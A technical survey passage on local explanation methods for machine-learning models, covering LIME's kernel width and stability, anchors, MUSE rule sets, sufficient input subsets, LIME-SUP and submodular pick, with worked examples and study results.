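Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out exactly how the kernel width affects LIME's coefficients on tabular data. Tabular LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default four with a quarter of the data in each. A component is present in a perturbation if the feature's value falls in the same bin as the input's.

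For a linear model with slope $a_j$ for feature $j$, and perturbations drawn from a normal distribution, the coefficient approaches

$$\beta_j=-\frac{a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}$$

as the number of perturbations grows. Here $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of perturbations in the input's bin, and $\theta_j$ depends on where the bin lies relative to the centre of the weighted perturbations. The formula is easier to read in an equivalent form:

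$$\beta_j=a_j\times(\text{weighted mean of the feature inside the bin}-\text{weighted mean outside it})$$

A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its coefficient is zero too, as it should be. But a feature that the model uses can also get a coefficient of zero. The centre of the weighted perturbations lies between the mean of the data and the input, and moves towards the input as the kernel narrows. If it reaches the midpoint of the bin, the two means are equal and the coefficient vanishes, however steep the slope. With $\xi$ for the input's value, $m$ for the bin's midpoint, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the data, this happens at the width

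$$\nu=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\xi-m}{m-\mu}}$$

which exists only if the midpoint lies between the mean and the input.

Suppose a model's output is ten times the value of a single feature, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The input is 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67.

| Kernel width | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| Very large | 4.3 |

With the narrowest kernel here, the coefficient has the wrong sign. The input is close to the top of its bin, so most of the weight outside the bin falls on higher values, which makes being inside the bin appear to lower the output.

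Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the model $10x_1-10x_2$. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's two slopes are the same size. With a width of 0.53, the first feature remained in the explanation but the second disappeared. They conclude that users should not take the size of the coefficients too seriously.

This analysis measures the distance between the actual values, whereas the default software counts how many features fall in a different bin from the input's. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default version. When the distance is based on this count, the width no longer affects the coefficients of a linear model. For more complicated models, a coefficient can still become zero at certain widths.

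### Explanations at different scales

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so if a coefficient changes sign with the kernel width, the method has made an error. For other models, the correct coefficient can depend on the scale. Zhang and colleagues created data in which a decision tree divides the inputs into six regions and three of eight features determine the label within each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region.

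For inputs in several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the regions from each other. When the researchers sampled ten times closer to one of these inputs, LIME found the three features that matter within its region. Both explanations describe the model, but the first helps explain why the input belongs to that region, while the second shows what would change the output inside it. A user who sees only one list of features can't tell which of these it shows.

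*OptiLIME* (2020) automatically chooses the kernel width that gives the most stable explanations while the surrogate still fits the model well enough locally. Wide kernels tend to give more stable explanations because they give weight to more perturbations, so choosing for stability alone could turn a local explanation into a description of the model's average behaviour.

### Perturbations with almost no weight

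A narrow kernel can also leave LIME with hardly any usable data. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) considers a photograph divided into 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, which it gives as the default for images. A perturbation missing half the patches, which is typical of random removal, gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and one missing a single patch gets about $10^{-7}$.

Only about one random perturbation in 50,000 keeps at least 19 of the 20 patches, so a run of 16,384 perturbations usually contains none. LIME's image version uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. With so little weight on the data, the penalty dominates and pulls the coefficients towards zero. For one photograph, two runs of 16,384 perturbations each had a Jaccard index below 0.4, and the surrogate's R-squared was close to zero.

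The proposed remedy is to draw perturbations in proportion to their weight and count them equally. As the number of samples grows, this converges to the same coefficients as LIME, but much faster. At a width of 1, the method removes each patch with a probability of 27 percent, so a typical perturbation is missing about five of the 20 patches. At a width of 0.25, it would remove a given patch only about once in nine million draws. Nearly every sample would then be the unchanged photograph, so the method still needs a sensible width.

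The weights vanish because the distance in this calculation depends on the number of missing patches. LIME's text version uses the share of missing words instead, so its weights don't vanish in this way. Implementations that measure distance differently can therefore produce very different weights at the same nominal width.

Smaller patches also make sampling harder. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that a certain number of perturbations is enough for stable coefficients, but this number grows with at least the seventh power of the number of patches, so doubling the patches multiplies it by at least 128. Real runs may need far fewer perturbations, since the paper doesn't prove that this many are necessary.

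### Perturbations unlike real inputs

Suppose the words A and B always occur together in real texts. One model outputs 1 if both are present, and another outputs 1 if A is present.

| Words present | Found in real texts | Model "A and B" | Model "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A only | No | 0 | 1 |
| B only | No | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The models agree on every real text, but LIME with equal weights gives A and B coefficients of 0.5 each for the first model, and 1 and 0 for the second. The difference comes entirely from texts that contain A but not B, which never occur outside the experiment.

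LIME should distinguish the models for a developer who wants to know what each one computes, but the distinction misleads someone who only wants to know how they treat real texts. The distinction may also be accidental, because the training data contains no example of A alone and so doesn't favor either rule. Someone can also exploit this gap between real inputs and perturbations to make the explanation of a harmful model look harmless.

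LIME can also generate unrealistic samples for tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the default version samples every feature independently, even if two features are highly correlated in the training data. It could therefore test a credit model on a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies this independent sampling as a source of inconsistent explanations.

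One remedy, DLIME, fits the surrogate only to real training cases near the input. It needs access to the training data, and Zhou and colleagues note that there may be few cases nearby. It also can't determine which of two features matters if they are always present or absent together. If A and B are such a pair, a small ridge penalty will divide the credit equally, giving both models coefficients of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The two explanations now match, as the models' outputs do on real texts, but the second explanation no longer shows that its model ignores B.

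For photographs, a method can fill the removed patches with realistic content instead of a plain colour. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ordinary LIME with two such variants, LILI and LIME-G. It ran each method ten times on 100 images and measured how well the rankings of the ten most important patches agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average scores were 0.889 for ordinary LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. More realistic perturbations did not make the explanations more repeatable in this study, though they may still be better evidence of how the model treats real photographs.

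### Small changes to the input

Explanations can also differ between two inputs that are nearly the same. A common measure, used by Slack and colleagues and described by Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, is the local Lipschitz constant:

$$L(x)=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

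Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of coefficients for input $x$, and $N(x)$ contains the inputs near $x$. A high value means that a small change in the input can greatly change the explanation.

The bins in tabular LIME can cause such jumps. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, apart from sampling noise, the default explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. In the example model, which outputs ten times its only feature, an input of 0.67 falls into the third bin and gets a coefficient of about 4.3, while an input of 0.68 falls into the fourth and gets about 16.9. The model's output rises only from 6.7 to 6.8 and its slope is 10 at both inputs, so the jump comes from the bins alone.

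In other cases the explanation should change. Suppose a credit model uses only income for applicants under 30 and only debts for everyone else. It refuses two applicants who are identical except that one is 29 and the other is 30. The first needs a higher income and the second needs lower debts, so an accurate explanation has to change abruptly at 30. A method that gave every applicant the same coefficients would have a perfect Lipschitz constant of zero, but its explanation would be useless to at least one of these two.

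Someone can distinguish these cases by testing the model on changed inputs, but not by comparing only the two original outputs. If raising the income changes the decision for the 29-year-old but not for the 30-year-old, the difference between the explanations is real.

Sampling noise complicates the measurement. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.02 and the two inputs are 0.001 apart, noise alone typically produces a ratio of around 28. Slack and colleagues report that, by this measure, their Bayesian methods were on average 53 percent more stable than LIME and SHAP. Some of that gain may come from more efficient sampling, which reduces the noise.

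*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how explanations of 120 cases changed when numerical features were converted into bins, and compared each change with the variation between repeated runs. With three bins, SHAP's scores typically shifted by about 5 percent of their total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between repeated runs. The highest-ranked features never changed. Some explanations changed substantially even though the model's output barely changed.

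Stability depends on the model too. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME's explanations for several kinds of tree ensemble. On German credit data, a random forest scored 0.791 and LightGBM, which uses gradient-boosted trees, scored 0.636. The random forest may have done better because it averages many separate trees, so no single tree has much effect on its output.

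### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often rank the features behind the same decision differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues call this the disagreement problem. In an experiment cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, even between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

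Local explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may describe the model over different neighbourhoods. Tan and colleagues show that LIME, Kernel SHAP and several other methods all fit a linear surrogate, but to different perturbations or with different weights. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the model's gradients at copies of the input with random noise added, which is equivalent to fitting a linear surrogate to those copies. As the noise shrinks to zero, the result becomes the ordinary gradient, which is the model's slope at the input.

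Suppose a model's output is $x-0.1\sin(20x)$, a steady rise with small ripples, and the input is 0.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Slope of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Close to zero (ordinary gradient) | −1.0 |
| 0.05 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 |

The ordinary gradient is negative because the output falls at first as $x$ rises above 0. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the perturbations cover several ripples, and the surrogate follows the overall rise. Each of the three slopes is correct for its own neighbourhood. If $x$ were a loan applicant's income, the last slope would be the most useful to someone hoping for a large pay rise. The first could help an auditor check whether tiny errors in the recorded income affect decisions.

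*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes checks to make before treating a disagreement between two explanation methods as meaningful. Both methods should explain the same output in terms of the same components and treat missing features the same way. The user should then compare each method's result with one from a longer run of the same method to see how much of the difference is sampling error. If the methods still disagree after these checks, the disagreement is substantive.

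These checks can explain why two rankings differ, but which ranking to use depends on what the user wants to know. For example, under the rule "A and B", a writer considering deleting a single word will learn more from removing one word at a time than from LIME's coefficients.

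## Explaining regions of the input space with rules

A list of LIME coefficients doesn't show which inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient for that sentence, but a reader who assumed the same for a sentence with "not good" would be wrong. The paper instead proposes anchors, which are rules that hold for the explained input and under which the model nearly always gives the same output. In this example, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the output is "positive". A reader can check whether a new sentence contains both words, and if it doesn't, the rule doesn't apply.

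Anchors also distinguish the rules "A and B" and "A or B", which Kernel SHAP explains identically. For a text containing words A and B, the anchor under "A and B" must include both words, because if only A is kept, the output still depends on B. Under "A or B", either word is enough.

### Precision and coverage

Two numbers describe an anchor $A$ for an input $x$. If $D$ is the distribution that perturbations come from, and $A(z)$ is 1 when a perturbation $z$ meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise, then

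$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z)=f(x)]\big],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[A(z)\big]$$

A rule's precision is the share of inputs matching it that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that match it. An earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), defined coverage as how often people think they can predict the model's output, and precision as how often those predictions are right. A computer can estimate the newer measures without human participants, but the measures don't account for people misreading a rule.

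Suppose a credit model has refused an applicant, and someone tests the rule "income under 20,000 means refusal" on 1,000 perturbations of the application. The rule matches 200 of them, and the model refuses 190 of those. The rule's precision is 190/200, or 0.95, and its coverage is 200/1,000, or 0.20.

The ten exceptions might be scattered at random, or they might be all the matching applicants who have a guarantor. In the second case, adding the condition "no guarantor" would raise precision to 1.00 and lower coverage to 0.19. If the user has asked for a precision of at least 0.90, both rules qualify, and a search that prefers high coverage will return the shorter one, leaving out a condition that the model uses. Users can't detect this omission from the precision figure, so it is worth looking at the exceptions.

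### Building an anchor

The search starts with an empty rule, which every input matches, and adds one condition at a time, each of which must be true of the input being explained. For an applicant who is 25, rents a flat and earns 18,000, the first candidates might be "under 30", "rents" and "income under 20,000".

To estimate a candidate rule's precision, the method has to run the model on perturbations that match the rule. Drawing the same number of perturbations for every candidate would waste most of them on poor candidates, so Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice of which candidate to sample as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is a machine, and a draw counts as a win if the model gives the perturbation the same output as the original input.

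Their algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At every step it draws one perturbation for the candidate with the highest estimate and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than a small tolerance above the first candidate's lower bound. If "income under 20,000" has an interval from 0.88 to 0.98 and "rents" has one from 0.48 to 0.72, the algorithm can choose between them without further draws.

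The chosen rule must then pass the threshold $\tau$ with high probability:

$$P\big(\text{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

With 190 successes in 200 draws, the true precision probably lies between about 0.92 and 0.98. That is enough to meet a threshold of 0.90 but not 0.95, the value in the paper, so the method would keep drawing until the whole interval lay above or below 0.95.

A search that keeps only one rule can't undo a poor first condition. The full method therefore uses beam search, which keeps the ten most precise rules at each length. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass the threshold. It can also drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far, because adding a condition never increases coverage. With a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.05, the explanations in the paper took a few seconds to a few minutes to generate.

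The perturbations depend on the type of data. For text, the method replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech, so sentences stay readable. For tables, it keeps the rule's conditions fixed and copies the rest of the row from a single other case, which avoids some of the impossible combinations that LIME creates by sampling each feature separately. For photographs, it keeps the rule's patches and covers the rest with another image. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that this is quite unrealistic, but the method showed that an image network would still confidently output "beagle" for a dog's head with no legs, underwater or in the sky.

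### What anchors look like in practice

Some anchors make a model's faults easy to see. When asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a photograph of a dog, one system answered "dog", and the anchor for that answer was the word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. For a model that predicts rearrest after prison, one anchor was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

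To measure how far the rules carry over to new cases, they applied each explanation to a held-out test set. They applied LIME's surrogates to every test case and, separately, to only those cases where the surrogate's probability exceeded a cut-off. They tuned the cut-off on the test set to match the anchors' precision, which a real user couldn't do. The table shows the results for gradient boosted trees.

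| Data | Anchor precision | LIME precision, every case | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage, with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Rearrest | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

Across three kinds of model, the average coverage of an anchor ranged from 1.1 to 28.6 percent, so a typical anchor, though precise, describes only a small part of the model's behaviour. On the rearrest data, precision fell slightly short of 95 percent because the guarantee applies to perturbations, which have a different distribution from the test cases.

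Anchors become very narrow near a decision boundary. For a married factory-type worker whom a model gave a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of the twelve features, including country, race, sex and age. An anchor this specific mostly shows that almost any change would alter the output. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's coefficients may be more useful in such cases. Two anchors with different outputs can also match the same new case, though high precision makes this unlikely.

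The Alan Turing Institute's guide to the method lists further limitations. The search requires continuous features to be divided into bins, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and it may find no suitable rule if the user sets the required precision too high. In principle, a rule that fixes every feature at its exact value always meets the requirement, but with bins even that rule covers a range of inputs, and the model's predictions may differ within it.

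### Two-level rules for a whole model

An anchor explains one decision. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, use rules to describe a classifier everywhere. Their method, MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), produces a two-level decision set. The outer conditions mark out a subspace, and the inner rules describe the model's outputs there. A credit model that uses only income for applicants under 30 and only debts for everyone else might get this explanation:

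| Outer condition | Inner condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Age under 30 | Income under 20,000 | Refuse |
| Age under 30 | Income of 20,000 or more | Approve |
| Age 30 or over | Debts over 10,000 | Refuse |
| Age 30 or over | Debts of 10,000 or less | Approve |

Someone aged 40 can skip the first two rows. An anchor for a refused 25-year-old would contain only the top row, so it would not show that the model treats older applicants differently.

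The rules have no order, so an input can match several of them or none. If several match, the explanation uses the one that agrees with the model most often. If none match, it uses the model's most common output for the training cases that no rule covers.

### How MUSE chooses its rules

MUSE takes its candidate conditions from frequent itemsets, which are combinations of feature values that occur together in at least a chosen fraction of the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues set this fraction at 1 percent, or about 330 people in a dataset of 33,000. They use Apriori, a standard algorithm that builds longer combinations only from shorter ones that are frequent. Any candidate can serve as an outer condition $q$ or an inner condition $s$, and each rule combines one $q$, one $s$ and an output $c$.

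The method then looks for the set of rules $R$ with the best weighted total of five terms. One measures disagreement with the model $B$ on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{disagreement}(R)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\{x\in\mathcal{D}: x\text{ satisfies }q_i\wedge s_i,\ B(x)\neq c_i\}\big|$$

MUSE also penalizes ambiguity, which it measures by counting the cases that match more than one rule. Two more penalties discourage long rules and using the same feature at both levels. An empty set of rules would incur none of the four penalties, so a fifth term rewards covering as many cases as possible. The researchers also set hard limits of 20 rules, five subspaces, and seven conditions in any one outer or inner part.

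Checking every possible set of rules would take too long, so MUSE starts from the single best rule and adds, deletes or swaps rules as long as each change improves the score by a minimum factor. It then repeats the search on the unused candidate rules and keeps the best set it finds. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that this set achieves at least about a fifth of the best possible score.

That guarantee means very little in practice. To keep the score from going negative, the method subtracts each penalty from its largest possible value, and these constants are far larger than the rest of the score. With 33,000 people and 1,000 candidates at each level, the constant for ambiguity is 33,000 trillion, while covering every person adds only 33,000. Unless the weights differ enormously, even an empty set of rules scores well above a fifth of the maximum. The experiments are much better evidence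 that the search works.

A user can also choose the features that define the subspaces. For example, a doctor might want to know how a model of depression treats people who smoke and people who don't exercise. MUSE then allows only smoking and exercise in the outer conditions, and the penalty for repeating features tends to keep these two features out of the inner rules.

### Fidelity and user results

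The main experiments explain a five-layer neural network that predicts depression. When rules averaged ten conditions, MUSE agreed with the network on about 80 percent of cases, while the other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule for the same fidelity. A preprint of the work, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), reports about 85 percent. Between 95 and 98 percent of cases matched at least one rule, and overlap between rules was only 1 to 2 percent. Ten conditions is still a lot to read, and such explanations are usually harder to read than the small table above.

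Thirty-three people each used the rules from one of three methods to answer five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to get the output "healthy".

| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 |
| Ordinary set of rules | 89.2% | 231 |
| Ordered list of rules | 83.7% | 369 |
| MUSE, with subspaces chosen to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 |

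A different group of 11 people produced the results in the last row. The time savings are large, but Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the explanation rather than the network, so the study shows that people can read these rules correctly. At 85 percent fidelity, someone who read every rule correctly would still be wrong about the network for about 15 percent of cases like those in the data.

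### Patterns too rare for frequent itemsets

Moradi and Samwald (2020) object in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* that frequent itemsets miss patterns that are rare but decisive. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 texts "sport", and the word "offside" occurs in eight texts, all among those 100. The word predicts the model's output perfectly, but a minimum frequency of 1 percent would exclude it because it occurs in only 0.8 percent of the texts.

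Their method groups real cases by the model's output and searches for itemsets strongly associated with each group. For an itemset $I$ and an output $C$, they define confidence as $P(I\mid C)/P(I)$, which most statisticians would call lift. For the word "offside" and the output "sport", this ratio is 0.08/0.008, or 10, so the word is ten times as common in texts labelled "sport" as in texts overall. Confidence usually means the share of cases containing the itemset that get the output, which is 100 percent in this example.

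Moradi and Samwald report gains of 9.3 percent in descriptive accuracy and 8.8 percent in interpretability over earlier methods. However, they accept a combination only if every smaller part of it also passes the threshold. They would therefore reject "not bad" if "bad" alone wasn't associated with positive reviews, although anchors express this kind of pattern well.

### Parts of an input that suffice alone

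An anchor is one sufficient rule, and there may be others. If a model's rule is "A or B", an anchor that names A doesn't show that B would also have been enough. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) address this in *What made you do this?* with sufficient input subsets. Each subset is a small group of one input's features that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when a neutral value, usually the average, replaces every other feature. The method looks for several subsets that share no features, and stops when the remaining features no longer support the decision.

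To find a group, the method masks one feature at a time, each time choosing the feature whose removal reduces the output least. Once it has masked everything, it restores features in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold again. For a text of 100 words, finding the first group requires computing 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 model outputs. The method then masks that group and searches the remaining features for another. It returns A and B as separate groups if the model's rule is "A or B", and as one group if the rule is "A and B".

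Carter and colleagues prove that no single feature can be dropped from a group, although a smaller group may exist elsewhere. When other methods picked the same number of words from beer reviews, those words often didn't keep the output above the threshold. The researchers also clustered the groups from many reviews to compare two networks that predicted how much a reviewer liked a beer's aroma. One network often relied on general praise such as "very nice", while the other relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma".

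These groups are sufficient only when the rest of the input is neutral. The word "good" might be enough by itself for a positive rating, yet "not good" could still get a negative one. An anchor is tested on perturbations that vary the surrounding words, so it applies to more inputs.

### Regions with a linear model in each

Rules that give one fixed output for a whole region suit classifiers, but in many regions a score changes steadily with income or age. *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a tree to divide the inputs and fits a linear surrogate in each region. At every branch, the method tries many splits, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split that best reproduces the black-box model's outputs. A variant splits where the black-box model's slopes change.

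An older method, KLIME, groups similar inputs by clustering before fitting the linear models. Clustering doesn't use the model's outputs, so it may divide the data where the model's behaviour doesn't change. Hu and colleagues compared KLIME with the tree method on simulated data whose true formula included the term $-0.5x_3^2$. A single straight line fitted to that curve is flat, but separate lines on either side of zero have slopes of about 1.1 and −1.1. The tree first split on $x_3$, close to zero. With eight regions, it reached an R-squared of 0.83 on test data, compared with 0.68 for the best clustering. On data about loan defaults, the scores were 0.75 and 0.59. The simulation was a hard case for clustering because the inputs had no natural groups.

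Reading eight separate linear models takes effort. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) instead gives one linear model for the larger region and lists only the changes for the smaller one. In its example, the price of a house under 2,500 square feet rises by $95,000 for every extra 1,000 square feet. For houses above that size, the explanation adds $120,000 to that rate. A penalty pushes as many of the changes as possible to zero, so readers have less to remember.

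The methods in this section differ most clearly in what they give the reader.

| Method | What it outputs | Where the output applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | One rule for one decision | Inputs that meet the conditions |
| Sufficient input subsets | Separate groups of features | The explained input, with the rest neutral |
| Confident itemsets | Feature values associated with an output | Real cases with that output |
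| MUSE | Rules grouped by subspace | The whole dataset, with a default for uncovered cases |
| LIME-SUP | A tree with a linear model in each region | The whole input space |
| Incremental explanations | One linear model and a list of changes | The whole input space |

### When a rule names the wrong feature

A rule can match a model's outputs closely and still be based on the wrong feature. Suppose a credit model refuses everyone who rents and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 950 either rent and have no savings, or don't rent and have savings. The rule "no savings means refusal" matches the model on those 950, a fidelity of 95 percent. But a renter who started saving because of this rule would still be refused.

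The rule is wrong for all 50 applicants for whom the two features differ, so an inspector could find the error by checking fidelity on those applicants alone. If the features always agreed, no set of real cases would reveal the error. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that in that case an explanation can have perfect fidelity without using the feature the model uses.

They also show how easily this happens with real data. Using records of about 32,000 defendants, they built a bail model from readable rules that included race and gender. They then used a modified version of MUSE to produce three sets of rules that imitate the bail model.

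| Race and gender in the rules | Prior jail terms and missed court dates in the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 97.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 98.9% |
| No | Yes | 98.2% |

The bail model used neither prior jail terms nor missed court dates. The last two rule sets differ in fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points, which gives little basis for choosing between them, although only one shows that the model used race.

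Changing one of two correlated features without the other can show which one the model uses. Anchors do this for tabular data by fixing the rule's conditions and taking the rest of the row from another case. Suppose a model refuses only applicants who rent, and half of all applicants rent. Fixing "no savings" and redrawing everything else would give refusals only about half the time, so the search would reject that rule. MUSE and confident itemsets use only real cases, so they can't run this check.

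### Few broad regions or many exact ones

Dividing the inputs into more regions usually raises fidelity but gives people more to read. Bo and colleagues measured the average gap between several explanations and the random forests they explained. The heart disease figures are in percentage points of predicted risk.

| Explanation | House prices | Heart disease | Fuel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
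| One linear model | $68,400 | 18.2 | 1.91 mpg |
| Two separate linear models | $48,500 | 15.5 | 1.08 mpg |
| One linear model plus changes | $53,800 | 15.7 | 1.11 mpg |
| A LIME explanation for every case | $32,400 | 8.9 | 0.53 mpg |

For house prices and fuel efficiency, a single split achieved more than half of the improvement from explaining every case separately, but for heart disease it achieved less than a third. Listing only the changes did not reduce accuracy much, except on house prices.

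Other results also suggest that a few well-placed regions can approximate a model well. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, R-squared rose from 0.27 with one linear model to 0.83 with eight regions. In the preprint of MUSE, five subspaces were enough for about 85 percent fidelity to the depression network, while LIME needed about 20 local explanations. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues avoid choosing a single number of regions by building a tree of explanations, with one for the whole dataset at the root and one for each case at the leaves. A user can stop at any level, but Bo and colleagues point out that the linear models at neighbouring levels may have little in common, which makes them hard to learn in sequence.

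Average fidelity also gives broad regions more weight than small groups. In the credit example, the ten low earners with guarantors are 1 percent of the 1,000 cases, so getting all ten wrong lowers a rule's fidelity by one percentage point. A method that penalises length may well produce such a rule. More regions could capture these groups, but each region would contain less data. The simulation had 25,000 training cases, or about 3,100 for each of the eight regions. A tree ten levels deep would have about 24 cases per region, which is very few for fitting a linear model with six features.

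## Selecting local explanations to represent the whole model

Running LIME on every case in a dataset can produce thousands of explanations, too many for someone checking the whole model to read. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the number a person is willing to read as a budget, $B$, and look for the $B$ cases that best show what the model relies on. Their method, submodular pick (called SP-LIME when combined with LIME), chooses cases whose explanations together contain the features that matter most across the dataset.

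### Submodular pick

The method starts with a LIME explanation for each of $n$ cases. It puts the absolute values of the coefficients in a matrix $W$, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. If an explanation doesn't use a feature, the entry is zero. The importance of feature $j$ is the square root of its column sum:

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}}$$

Because of the square root, a feature that appears in 100 explanations counts ten times as much as one that appears in a single explanation with the same coefficient. The coverage of a set $V$ of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

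$$c(V)=\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\big[W_{ij}>0\text{ for some }i\in V\big]\,I_j$$

Suppose there are four explanations and every nonzero coefficient is 1. Feature 1 appears in three explanations, feature 2 in two and feature 3 in one, so their importances are 1.73, 1.41 and 1.

| Case | Features in its explanation | Gain as first pick | Gain as second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 3.15 | Already picked |
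| C | 1 and 2 | 3.15 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Greedy search picks B first (or C, which ties with it). A and C then add nothing, so it picks D second, although D's only feature is the least important of the three.

Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large datasets, but greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least $1-1/e$ (about 63 percent) of the best coverage score because coverage always has diminishing returns. This guarantee only covers which features the reader sees, and a reader could see every feature and still be unable to predict the model's outputs.

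The columns must also mean the same thing in every row. Columns for words meet this requirement, but columns for image patches don't, because the seventh patch of one photograph is unrelated to the seventh patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as their colours, but leave this to future work.

### What coverage leaves out

The absolute values in $W$ hide the direction of an effect. Suppose a credit model's score rises with age until 50 and falls after that, and 70 of 100 applicants are under 50. LIME should give age a positive coefficient for most of the younger applicants and a negative one for most of the older ones. $W$ does not distinguish the two, so once the method has picked a 30-year-old, adding a 70-year-old does not improve the coverage of age. The reader would probably conclude that the model always favours older applicants.

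Coverage also doesn't depend on how much a feature matters in the case that represents it. An explanation in which income has a coefficient of 0.01 covers income as fully as one in which it has a coefficient of 0.9. The selection can also omit combinations of features. In the example with four cases, the reader never sees A, the only case that feature 1 decided alone.

Rare features get low importance scores. If income appears in 2,500 explanations and having a guarantor appears in one, all with coefficients of 1, their importances are 50 and 1. When a model uses thousands of words and only a few explanations can be shown, a rare but decisive word is unlikely to appear unless it occurs alongside common ones. *NormLime* (2019) instead averages a feature's relative importance over only the explanations that use it, so rarity doesn't lower the score. But a single explanation can then put a feature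 at the top, and single LIME explanations are often unstable.

### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested submodular pick on simulated users. They added ten artificial features to a set of reviews. Each feature appeared in 10 percent of the reviews in one class and 20 percent in the other in the training and validation data, but in 10 percent of both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests until the two forests' accuracy was within 0.1 percent on the validation data but differed by at least 5 percent on the test data, so validation accuracy was no use in telling which was better.

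The simulated user saw some explanations from each forest and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than LIME with randomly picked cases, and its advantage was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature it saw, which real people can't be expected to do.

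The human study used two versions of the classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The second was trained after many of the words that wouldn't generalise had been removed. To measure how well both versions worked outside the original data, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
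|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone going by test accuracy would choose the original classifier. The participants, recruited online and not experts in machine learning, saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation. They had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. The four conditions, with 100 people in each, combined two explanation methods (LIME and a simpler one that removes words one at a time) with two ways of picking the posts. People did well in all four, but submodular pick improved their choices considerably, and LIME did better than the simpler method.

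No group judged the classifiers from the posts and predictions alone, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The task also favoured explanations, because the classifiers differed in words that a person had already recognised as irrelevant.

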